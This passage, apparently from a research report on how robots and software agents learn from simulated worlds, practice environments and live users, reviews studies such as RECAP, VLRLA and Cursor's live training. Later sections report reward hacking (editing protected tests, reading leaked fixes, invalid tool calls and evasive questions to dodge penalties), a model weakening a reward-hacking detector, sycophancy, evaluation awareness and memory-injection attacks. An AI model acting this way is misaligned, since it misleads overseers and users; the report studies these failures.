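Waymo's cars also use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and ordinary video contains no lidar readings. Waymo therefore trained the model further to produce matching camera images and lidar readings for its own sensors. Engineers can control a scene by changing how the car drives, by moving other road users and traffic signals, or by describing the weather or a whole scene in words. They can rerun a recorded drive to see what might have happened if the car had not yielded. The model can also convert dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have registered.

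Waymo says that the invented events are highly realistic, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that it published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. The company could check the model's predictions of ordinary traffic against recorded drives, but it has no lidar recording of an elephant to compare with if its fleet has never met one. The generated lidar readings combine what the model learned about elephants from video with what it learned about lidar from other objects.

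Hafner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models such as Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of objects interacting. This may matter less for Waymo's version, because Waymo adapted the model later and most driving avoids contact with other objects. But the safe response still depends partly on how an elephant moves or how a car's tyres grip in a flood.

The scenes can still be useful without being accurate in every detail. As with domain randomisation, a wide range of strange situations may reveal weaknesses that ordinary ones would not. If the software drives straight at a generated elephant, engineers have something to investigate. A safe stop is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a real elephant. Waymo also can't use the scenes to estimate how often such events happen.

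### Robots that train in learned worlds

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, used a learned world to improve a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their two-armed robot had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack and zip a backpack, and close a box. For each short sequence of H movements that the policy proposes, one network predicts the camera images, and another rates how close each image is to finishing the task. The sequence's score is

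A = (average rating of the H predicted images) − (rating of the present image).

If the present scene has a rating of 0.4 and the predicted images average 0.5, the sequence scores 0.1. The policy learns to produce movements that match a given score. On the real robot, the researchers give it a high score to match.

With this scoring, the model never has to predict a whole task. Yang and colleagues let it predict at most two sequences in a row before starting again from a recorded scene. They trained the rating network on both failures and successes so that it would detect failed grasps.

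The real robot then succeeded in 85% of attempts at sorting, 85% at packing and 95% at closing the box. The same starting model, trained only on demonstrations, reached 35%, 30% and 35%. The best alternative for each task, which learned from recorded trials or human corrections, reached 50%, 50% and 60%.

The policy still needed recorded data. In a separate test on sorting, it succeeded 50% of the time when recordings made up 60% of its training data. With 10% recordings, it succeeded 5% of the time, which the researchers attribute to forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. With 90% recordings, it succeeded 30% of the time, perhaps because it had too little room to improve on them.

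Wang and colleagues trained policies only on demonstrations generated in 3D World Simulator. With 100 generated demonstrations for each of three tasks, these policies performed about as well on the real robot as policies trained on 100 real ones. The simulator had learned from about two hours of real recordings per task, so the generated demonstrations still derived from the robot's experience.

World Labs (2026) also builds its simulation from real data. Its "real-to-sim-to-real" system first records the real robot, objects and demonstrations of the task, then uses the recordings to build the simulation in which the policies train. In a post about the system, the company says that the policies learned with "zero real-world training data", which may be true of the policies but not of the simulation. It also says that robots then ran for an hour without help on five tasks, including plugging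 in cables and moving test tubes.

### Can a learned world pick the better policy?

A simulator with inaccurate success rates can still be useful if it ranks policies correctly, because a company can then test only the best ones on real robots. *WorldGym* tests this with a model that generates video from a single real image. The policy acts in the video, and a vision-language model judges whether it succeeded. The success rates correlated strongly with real ones, and the model usually ranked policies correctly across different versions and sizes, although the researchers acknowledge that realistic contact with objects remains difficult.

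Wang and colleagues also report a high correlation across four types of policy and three tasks, but they give no coefficient in the text. They ran each policy 20 times in the model and 20 times on the robot. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 27% to 73%. Twenty trials are therefore enough to distinguish a good policy from a poor one, but not to distinguish two similar policies.

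World Labs tested each version of its policies for handing over a cube in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. It says policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, but it too gives no correlation coefficient. With 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval around a 50% success rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so the number of real trials limits how precisely anyone can check the simulator.

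These comparisons don't show that the ranking would hold for a new task or a policy that behaves very differently. A bias towards success could also hide the difference between two policies if one fails in a way the model never learned to predict. Xu and colleagues did not test whether their repair improves rankings.

Prediction length also matters, because a policy that drops an object after 20 seconds looks fine in an 8-second video. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* claims that the company's own model can predict up to 30 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for Google's Veo Robotics.

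### Agents that could look ahead but seldom gained from it

An agent could also use a world model while it works, trying an action there before taking it for real. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families could do this. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. At each step, the agent could act in the real environment or try an action in a copy of it.

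The copy was exact, so its predictions were always right. Yet access to it lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models by between 4 and 8 percentage points. One model's rate did not change, GPT-5-mini's rose by 2 points, and GPT-5's rose by 1 point. When the researchers required agents to try each action in the copy first, average performance fell on every task.

Llama 4 Maverick used the copy to look ahead at least once in more than 99% of tasks and lost 8 points, while GPT-5 used it in 21%. Some agents kept planning without making progress, or repeated the same actions. Agents that ran more simulations tended to do worse, though this may be partly because they ran more on harder problems.

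Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about images and let them use a video generator to simulate what might happen. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of questions, GPT-5 never used it, and average accuracy changed by no more than one point.

The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so later models may do better. The study also relied on instructions and examples in the prompt, and Qian and colleagues suggest training agents to decide when to simulate and what to try. Dreamer 4 and RISE don't have to make that decision because they run simulations only during training.

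## How do robots learn on the job?

A robot that learns on the job practises with the actual towels, boxes and coffee machines, so there is no reality gap. But its developers have to supply several things that a simulator provides automatically.

### What real practice requires

In a simulator, a line of code can check whether a shirt is folded, but on a real table a person has to judge the result or engineers have to build a detector. A software agent can sometimes learn from its users' replies, but a robot folding laundry in an empty room gets no replies. Someone also has to crumple the shirt again after each real attempt, whereas a simulator resets instantly.

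Mistakes also do more harm in the real world than in simulation, because a robot that drops a cup may break it, and a stronger robot may hurt someone. Practice on real robots therefore usually needs a supervisor and equipment that can survive rough treatment.

Picking objects out of a bin avoids most of these difficulties. The robot can check whether it is holding something, then drop the object back in the bin and try again, and a failed grasp rarely breaks anything. In 2018, Google researchers used this task to train QT-Opt, a system that learned from about 580,000 real grasps. Few other tasks allow so much practice. At 200 seconds each, one robot would need more than three and a half years to make 580,000 attempts at an espresso.

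Human help can greatly reduce the number of attempts a robot needs to learn a task. In HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a robot starts with some demonstrations and then practises while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. Reinforcement learning uses both the corrections and the rewards for finishing the task. On several tasks, the success rate rose to 100% and the person eventually no longer had to intervene. A method that only imitated people did not improve steadily when given the same amount of demonstration and correction. Shi, Tang and colleagues report in *VLRLA* (2026) that practice with methods of this kind takes tens of minutes to hours.

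HIL-SERL did less well in another team's tests on five tasks, reported in *Res-HIL* (2026), which presents a rival method. After ten minutes of practice, HIL-SERL succeeded in 90% of attempts at putting a peg in a hole, 30% and 10% at two other insertion tasks, and none at two cable tasks. By the end of training, its success rates had risen to 100%, 94% and 84% on the insertion tasks but were still zero on the cable tasks. The rival method, which improves a pretrained policy, reached at least 88% on all five.

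It may be possible to automate some of the supervision. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the human interventions with automatic ones, and its method needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

### RECAP: learning from good and bad attempts

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, a method for improving a large vision-language-action model through practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used it to train the model that gives the paper its name. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then from demonstrations of the particular task. After that, it improved in rounds of three steps:

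1. **Collect attempts.** The robot tries the task many times. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. **Train a value function.** A second network learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how far the robot is from finishing the task.
3. **Retrain the policy.** The value function helps to label each movement in the data as good or bad, and the policy trains on all of them.

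Human corrections matter because a policy trained only to imitate people tends to make small mistakes that lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes bigger ones. Physical Intelligence's post *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that corrections show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes. But a person can't correct every small hesitation, so the robot also has to learn from the results of its attempts.

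The reward is the same for every task:

- −1 for each step before the end;
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt;
- a large penalty at the end of a failed one.

A success that takes 2,000 steps therefore earns about −2,000, a slower success earns less, and a failure earns the least. Nobody has to write separate rewards for grinding the coffee or folding a sleeve. The value function V learns to predict the total reward from any moment to the end of the attempt. In practice, its predictions are scaled to between −1 and 0 so long and short tasks are comparable.

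A value function can also help find the cause of a failure. If the robot picks up an espresso machine's coffee holder at the wrong angle, it may not get into trouble until it tries to insert the holder. A good value function would already give a lower value after the bad grasp.

### How RECAP labels a movement

The label depends on the advantage, which measures whether the robot did better or worse than expected over the next 50 steps:

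A = (reward over those steps) + V(after them) − V(before them).

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 2,000 steps to fold a shirt. If the robot lines up the edges well, the function might predict 1,900 remaining steps after the first 50. The advantage is then −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = +50, because the robot is now expected to finish 50 steps sooner. If it crumples the shirt instead and the prediction rises to 2,300, the advantage is −50 − 2,300 + 2,000 = −350.

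An advantage above a chosen threshold gets the label "Advantage: positive", and any other gets "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data was labelled positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to about 10%. They labelled all human corrections positive, assuming that the experts had acted well.

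The policy receives the label as part of its text input and learns which movements go with each label. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label. RISE, the method that scored imagined camera images, uses the same idea.

Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy. Suppose the robot grasped a handle from the left in 70% of the recorded attempts and from the right in 30%. Left grasps were positive 20% of the time and right grasps 80%. Among the positive examples, the share of right grasps is

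0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%.

If the policy learns these proportions exactly, asking it for a positive action raises its rate of correct grasps from 30% to 63%. But if nobody ever grasped the handle from above, the labels don't make the policy any more likely to try it.

### What practice added

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with two earlier Physical Intelligence models, π0.5 and π0.6, and with versions of π∗0.6 that had not practised. The final model did best on all the main tasks. The table shows how much it practised and how much it improved over the version trained only on demonstrations of the task.

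| Task and time limit | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | 600 | 0 | 50% more successes per hour |
| Fold varied laundry, 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half the failure rate |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | More than twice as many successes per hour, about half the failure rate |
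| Assemble, label and stack a box, 600 seconds | 1,200 | 720 | Twice as many successes per hour |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round of practice and rose only after the second.

According to the company's post, the espresso success rate also more than doubled. But if the failure rate only halved and ended below 10%, the success rate must have started at around 80% or more, which is too high to double. The two accounts probably use different starting points, and the paper's comparison gives the better estimate of what practice added.

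The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, according to the paper, while the post describes a run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Another robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home over more than two hours, and a third assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. These runs show that the system can work for a long time, but not how many attempts failed.

Two other reinforcement learning methods, trained on the same data for T-shirts and shorts, barely improved on the version without practice. One of them gives much less weight to poor attempts, and its policy was slow. That supports RECAP's approach of keeping poor attempts and labelling them, though the comparison covers only one task.

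In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier version often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text describes this as learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections. The T-shirts and shorts task is therefore better evidence that a robot can improve from its own attempts. In that task, the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert, which made useful corrections hard to give.

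### Why each round starts again

RECAP changes the robot's policy only between rounds of work. The robot collects a batch of attempts, the researchers retrain the networks, and the robot starts the next round with the new policy. In a conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that each retraining took an average of about 200 hours of computing on a single high-end graphics processor, though the work can be split across several.

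In each round, both networks restart from their pretrained versions and train on all the data collected so far for the task. The researchers found that this helped prevent drift. If training continued from the previous round's policy, a bad habit from that round could shape both the next attempts and the next network. Restarting removes the habit from the network, and the value function can label the attempts that contain it as bad.

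The researchers also trained a separate copy of the model for each task. The copy that makes coffee does not also have to be able to fold boxes, so these experiments don't show whether one robot could keep learning new skills without losing old ones.

### Forgetting

A network uses many of the same parameters for different skills, so training it only on a new task can change parameters that its earlier skills depend on, and those skills can be lost. Some studies in simulation had found large pretrained robot models fairly resistant to this forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, suspected that those studies used tasks that were too similar, or that the models had already seen in pretraining.

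Researchers trained π0.5 on five real tasks in turn: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. They then did the same with five tasks that use two arms. Scores are out of 100 and give partial credit for completing some of the steps.

| Training | One-arm tasks | Two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All tasks at once | 82.6 | 83.2 |
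| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

After learning to push the box, the model trained without replay scored 85 on that task but zero at hanging up the cup. Replay prevented this forgetting by mixing some old demonstrations into the new training. For the one-arm tasks, Zhu and colleagues kept about 100 old demonstrations in total and used them in a fifth of the training steps. Keeping only about ten worked nearly as well. With old demonstrations in just a twentieth of the steps, the model lost an average of 21 points on earlier tasks, while using them in half of the steps made new tasks harder to learn.

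When the researchers alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, the model lost much of its two-arm skill until they replayed the two-arm demonstrations more often. With that change, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of only 2.7 points over a sequence of ten tasks.

A vision-language-action model can keep learning from real data without forgetting much, at least over ten tasks, if its developers keep some of the old data. But all the data came from people demonstrating tasks by remote control. A robot that learned from its own attempts would also need to tell good attempts from bad ones.

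### Adapting with fixed weights

A robot can also adapt without changing its network's weights, so it doesn't overwrite what they already encode. Shi and colleagues' VLRLA, from October 2026, adds a memory module to π0.5 and keeps the weights of both fixed while the robot works. The module stores information about what the robot saw and did in earlier attempts and what reward it got. It uses this information to adjust the signals that pass from the part of π0.5 that interprets images and instructions to the part that produces movements.

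The module first has to learn how to use such a history. For a task with fruit, the researchers assembled training sequences of four attempts. The robot made the first attempt alone. A person controlled it for the first third of the second attempt, two thirds of the third attempt and nearly all of the fourth. The module learned to continue the improvement from one attempt to the next.

On the real robot, π0.5 alone put the fruit in the right container in 21 of 45 attempts. With the module, the robot succeeded in 19 of 45 first attempts and 28 of 45 fourth attempts. The result is promising, but with so few trials, chance could explain much of the difference. The pattern of the training data could also have taught the module to act more like an expert on the fourth attempt, whatever happened in the first three.

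A test with two plates is more convincing. The instruction was to put a power adapter "into the plate", but only one colour of plate earned a reward, and the robot was not told which, so its first choice could be right only about half the time. Its success rate rose after that attempt, once it had received a reward or missed one. Like the hand that inferred the size of its cube, the robot had formed a belief from experience without changing its network.

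In simulation, VLRLA raised the average success rate from 53.3% to 60.6% on six tasks absent from its training. Reinforcement learning that changed the weights reached 60.8%. VLRLA's improvements last only as long as its memory, though in simulation the researchers could load the history from one run to give another a better start.

### Correcting a world model during a task

Another method changes the weights, but only until the end of the task. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, work mainly at New York University. Their agent has a learned world model f, which turns each camera image into a list of numbers z and predicts how an action will change it. The agent has an image of its goal and repeats these steps:

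1. It predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions and chooses the one that should end up closest to the goal.
2. It carries out the first few actions and observes the real result.
3. It makes one small change to the model's weights to reduce the average of ‖f(z, a) − z′‖² over the five most recent observations, where a is the action and z′ is what followed.
4. It plans again with the corrected model.

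The agent goes back to its original weights for the next task, so it can't permanently forget what it knew before, but it also doesn't keep what it learned.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent only in simulation, where it had to push blocks into place and find its way through mazes. The corrections nearly doubled its success rate with block shapes it had never trained on. In the timing tests, they added at most 0.03 seconds to each round of planning. The corrections also raised the success rate of a model with little training data from 28.1% to 60.8% on a familiar shape. An uncorrected model with 16 times as much data reached 43.5%.

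Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *GOALPOST* that the corrections raised the success rate on four shapes by 25.4 points, mainly by shifting all of the model's predictions by the same amount rather than by teaching it how each block responds to a push.

Such a shift can help even if the model learns nothing new about how one push differs from another. Suppose a block should stop at 10 centimetres, and the model predicts that three possible pushes will move it 8, 10 and 12 centimetres. In reality, every push falls 2 centimetres short. The agent chooses the second push, and the block stops at 8. If the correction lowers all three predictions by 2, the agent chooses the third push and reaches the goal. It could have done the same with the old predictions by aiming for 12. In general, if the correction adds δ to every prediction ẑ, its effect on the distance to the goal g is the same as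 moving the goal:

‖(ẑ + δ) − g‖ = ‖ẑ − (g − δ)‖.

The agent kept 94% of the gain when Zou and colleagues added only this shift to the original model, and almost none when they removed the shift from the corrected model. Making each correction four times as large made the model's predictions clearly worse on data it had not trained on, but increased the gain in success to 29.9 points. A robot can therefore get better at a task while its world model gets worse, so anyone reusing the corrected model would have to test its predictions separately.

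The shift helped in all 32 settings the researchers tried, but removing it took away most of the gain in only 18. In some of the other 14, better predictions about individual actions may also have contributed.

### Supervision, labour and safety

RECAP still depends on a lot of human work. People judged the result of every attempt and set up the next one, and an expert took part in about half of the espresso attempts. If every attempt had used its full time limit, the espresso data would have taken about 47 hours of robot time and the box data about 320 hours. Amin and colleagues report the number of attempts but not how many hours people worked, so the total amount of labour is unclear.

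VLRLA learned the two-plate task from 185 human demonstrations, about 37 minutes of recorded movement. For the fruit task, the paper's main text gives about 140 training episodes, but the appendix lists 391, each with a human judgement of success. Once trained, the robot needed no further corrections, but it still needed a reward after each attempt.

The choice of robots and tasks also kept the experiments fairly safe. RECAP's robot had two arms on a fixed base, so it could not fall over or drive into anyone, and the serious mistakes in the espresso test included dropping the coffee holder and spilling coffee. The robot started with a policy that could already attempt the task, and it tried new movements only through small random variations and human corrections. This makes dangerous behaviour less likely than starting from nothing, but it also makes the robot less likely to discover a very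 different way of doing the task. Engineers can add explicit limits on what a robot may try. These limits would matter more for a robot that lifts patients or works near children, where one failed attempt could injure someone.

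## How do software agents learn from practice environments and live users?

Practice is easier to arrange for software agents than for robots. An agent that writes code or answers customers works mostly with files and databases, so engineers can copy these, let the agent change the copies, and delete them afterwards. Coding agents get most of their practice this way. Some companies also train agents on the reactions of real users, and many agents keep notes on their own work.

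### Inside a practice environment

To train an agent to fix bugs, engineers can copy a code repository, which holds a program's files and their history, as it stood just before a programmer fixed a particular bug. The agent gets a description of the bug and tools for reading and editing files and running commands. When it submits its work, a grader runs tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. The result becomes the reward for reinforcement learning.

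*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the environment from the task. The environment consists of the possible states, the available actions and what each action does. The task adds a reward, a starting point and an end. Engineers can therefore use one code repository for many tasks, such as fixing a bug or making the program faster. But even in a perfect copy of the repository, the agent can learn the wrong thing if the grader rewards something other than a proper fix.

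In real work, by contrast, users mistype their requests, outside services fail, and most of what an agent produces has no tests.

### What the copy leaves out

In a June 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues sort the reality gap into errors of observation, action, transition and reward. The paper mainly proposes a research programme for software agents, but it also cites measurements of one observation error. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate in using tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied Chinese words into fields that accept only English. All five models compared made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, so the errors don't simply reflect how well a model knows the language.

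*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured all four kinds of error by testing 21 models, most of them small, on 199 tool-use tasks altered in 22 ways. Each alteration was based on a documented failure of a real system or on earlier research.

| What changed | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typing errors and rephrased text (observation) | Under 5 points |
| Extra tools that are easy to confuse with the right one (action) | 10 to 20 points |
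| A tool that fails the first time (transition) | About 30 points |
| Misleading information about a tool's cost or speed (reward) | About 40 points |

Many of the reward errors came from models trusting tool names. A model would choose a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even though the description listed a higher cost. After a tool failure, a model could earn full credit by trying again. One model with 3 billion parameters made no second call in nearly half of its failures, and often just told the user the tool wasn't working.

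Larger models did not reliably do better. In one family, accuracy on the unaltered tasks rose from 71% to 78% between the 8-billion and 32-billion versions, but the drop caused by tool failures grew from 30 points to 40. Domain randomisation, which helped OpenAI's robot hand, helped here too. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on altered examples, none of which contained a tool failure, its drop from tool failures shrank from 31.5 points to 23.1, apparently because it had become more likely to try again.

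Phone agents have similar trouble. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added pop-ups, delays and layout changes to a standard set of phone tasks, and the success rates of eight open models fell by 13 to 36 points. When the font size or screen orientation changed, agents kept tapping where a button would normally have been. Delayed or lost taps did the least harm, because the agents usually tapped again. Some agents closed pop-ups at once, while others worked through every page of an advertisement and ran out of steps.

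In both studies, the researchers added the problems on purpose, so the losses measure how sensitive agents are to them, not how often agents fail in everyday use. The largest commercial models might also be less sensitive.

### Simulated customers are too easy

An agent that deals with people also needs a user to practise with, usually one simulated by a language model. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer has a goal, such as booking a flight. The agent can look up and change records, and the grader checks whether the database ends up in the expected state.

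For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 of these tasks, and had 31 language models play the same parts. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulated customers gave too much information at the start and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%.

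The grader was also a poor guide to what people wanted. Customers judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. An agent that learned from this grader would often be rewarded for leaving a customer dissatisfied.

A better prompt may not make simulated customers more realistic. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, and its overall similarity to real customers fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. The comparison with people is also limited, because the participants were role-playing too and had no real flights at stake.

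Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the user. Agents did better with simulated users than with people on moderately difficult tasks, and worse on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on them for testing could release an agent that served these customers worse than its test results suggested.

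### When the copy contains the answer

A copied repository can include the solution. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents for several kinds of task, one agent looked up the programmer's fix in the repository's history. Another copied a finished version of the missing code from a leftover build folder. The researchers removed such material and restored the protected test files so agents could not raise their scores by editing them.

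Closing these gaps matters because a model that learns to exploit one grader can go on to exploit others in different ways. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on number puzzles where they could override the program that checked the answers. On ordinary coding problems, the models then cheated by writing code that returned exactly the answers the visible tests expected. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed those tests looked like exploits.

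The tendency can also spread beyond coding, which Jose and Stastny tried to prevent with documents. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on coding tests, then trained it in real coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. Once the model had learned to cheat, they asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, and it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of attempts. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers chose conditions that made cheating likely, so the study shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often it does.

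METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation in July had reached real outside systems, so practice is not automatically harmless.

### Telling a test from real work

If an agent can tell that it is being tested, even a perfect grader would not establish how it behaves after release. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

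A model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on unprompted awareness. There is some evidence that models represent the difference between test prompts and real ones without being asked about it, though a model can represent the difference without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six open models, and at each model's best layer the probe separated the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.7.

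Developers can also count how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates in safety tests and in real use for the Beam model, except in tests where a user tries to talk the model out of its rules. This suggests that the other tests look realistic, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Cursor trains on its users

Live training avoids some of these problems, because the agent's experience comes from real work. In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, described how it trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle with four steps:

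1. **Collect reactions.** The editor records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. **Adjust the model.** Reinforcement learning changes all of Composer's weights to favour behaviour that earned better reactions.
3. **Test the new version.** Cursor runs it on a set of benchmarks to check that it has not become significantly worse.
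4. **Release it.** If the results are good, users get the new version and the cycle begins again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. It needs to be fast because users' reactions should concern the version Cursor is training, or one very close to it. Training on feedback about an older version could push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if users of last week's version wanted shorter answers and the current version already gives them, the old reactions would make its answers too short.

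Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With live training, users kept the agent's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These are small improvements to a model that had already trained on recorded data and in practice environments. Cursor's post gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much users would notice.

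Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that a simulated user always adds modelling error. Studies with τ-bench support this, because simulated customers were more cooperative than people and made agents look more capable. Those studies covered only customer service, though, and programmers may be easier or harder to imitate. Training with live users avoids the error of simulating them but introduces another, because the reward is only an estimate of what the user wanted.

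Cursor found two cases in which Composer had learned to exploit that estimate. In one, Cursor originally threw away examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Suppose Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task, and scores 1 for success and −1 for failure. A proper attempt then scores an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid request carries no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad examples.

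In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of writing code. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by making none. This is harder to detect than an invalid request because some questions are useful. The reward never made asking another question a worse choice than a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

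Jackson and colleagues say that live training makes reward hacking more likely, because a model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores reactions, but also harder to get away with, because real users object when they don't get what they need. If the reward captures what users want, they write, then raising it "by definition" produces a better model. That is true, but designing such a reward is difficult. In the case of the questions, the company found the problem through its own monitoring, because someone was already tracking how often Composer made edits.

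### When users teach the wrong thing

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to improve by talking to people. Users sent Tay racist and abusive messages, and it began to post similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the text that strangers chose to send it. Microsoft had tested Tay with various groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but said afterwards that it had overlooked the specific weakness that a coordinated group exploited. Its apology did not explain the weakness. Users could also tell Tay to repeat a message, so some of the offensive posts may have involved no learning. Still, the case shows that testing with cooperative people is a poor guide to what hostile users will teach an agent.

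The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is more troubling in one respect, because nobody attacked the system. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

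The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before the release, it had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that specifically measured flattery, and it released the update because the other results were good. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release.

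The user trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. If people like flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both. The same concern applies to Cursor's results, which also measure users' reactions. These reactions are a more reliable measure for code than for conversation, since a program that doesn't work will usually annoy its owner before long. But a user may keep an edit with a hidden security flaw for months, and it would count as a success during that time.

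### Learning through notes

An agent can also learn from its work without any change to its weights. After a task, it writes a note about what worked, and a program stores the note. When a similar task comes up, the program finds the note and adds it to the text that the model reads, alongside the system prompt. The added information changes how the model acts.

Keeping notes from earlier tasks can improve an agent's results a lot. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a series of puzzles in which it had to combine four numbers to make 24. It solved about 10% of them without notes. When it could keep notes, it solved 99%, because it wrote a short Python program to search for the answer, saved the program and reused it.

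False notes work the same way. Suppose an agent writes a false note after 2% of its tasks and nobody removes any. After 100 tasks, the chance that its memory contains at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Each false note can mislead the agent on similar tasks, and the agent may then store the resulting mistake as another example to follow. Xiong and colleagues measured this effect in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). When a new task closely resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce very similar output, errors included. Storing only selected records and deleting poor ones improved performance by an average of 10 points over keeping everything.

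Other people can also plant false notes in an agent's memory. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), Dong and colleagues tested agents whose users shared a memory. An attacker with only an ordinary user's ability to send requests succeeded in adding harmful records in more than 95% of attempts on average. In most of the tests, these records then made the agent act wrongly for another user more than 70% of the time. A planted note keeps working after the attacker has left, whereas Tay's users had to keep sending messages to influence it.

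One advantage of notes over weights is that people can read and delete them. This helps only if someone checks the notes, and even then, a note that describes a plausible shortcut may not look wrong.

### How cheating spreads between agents

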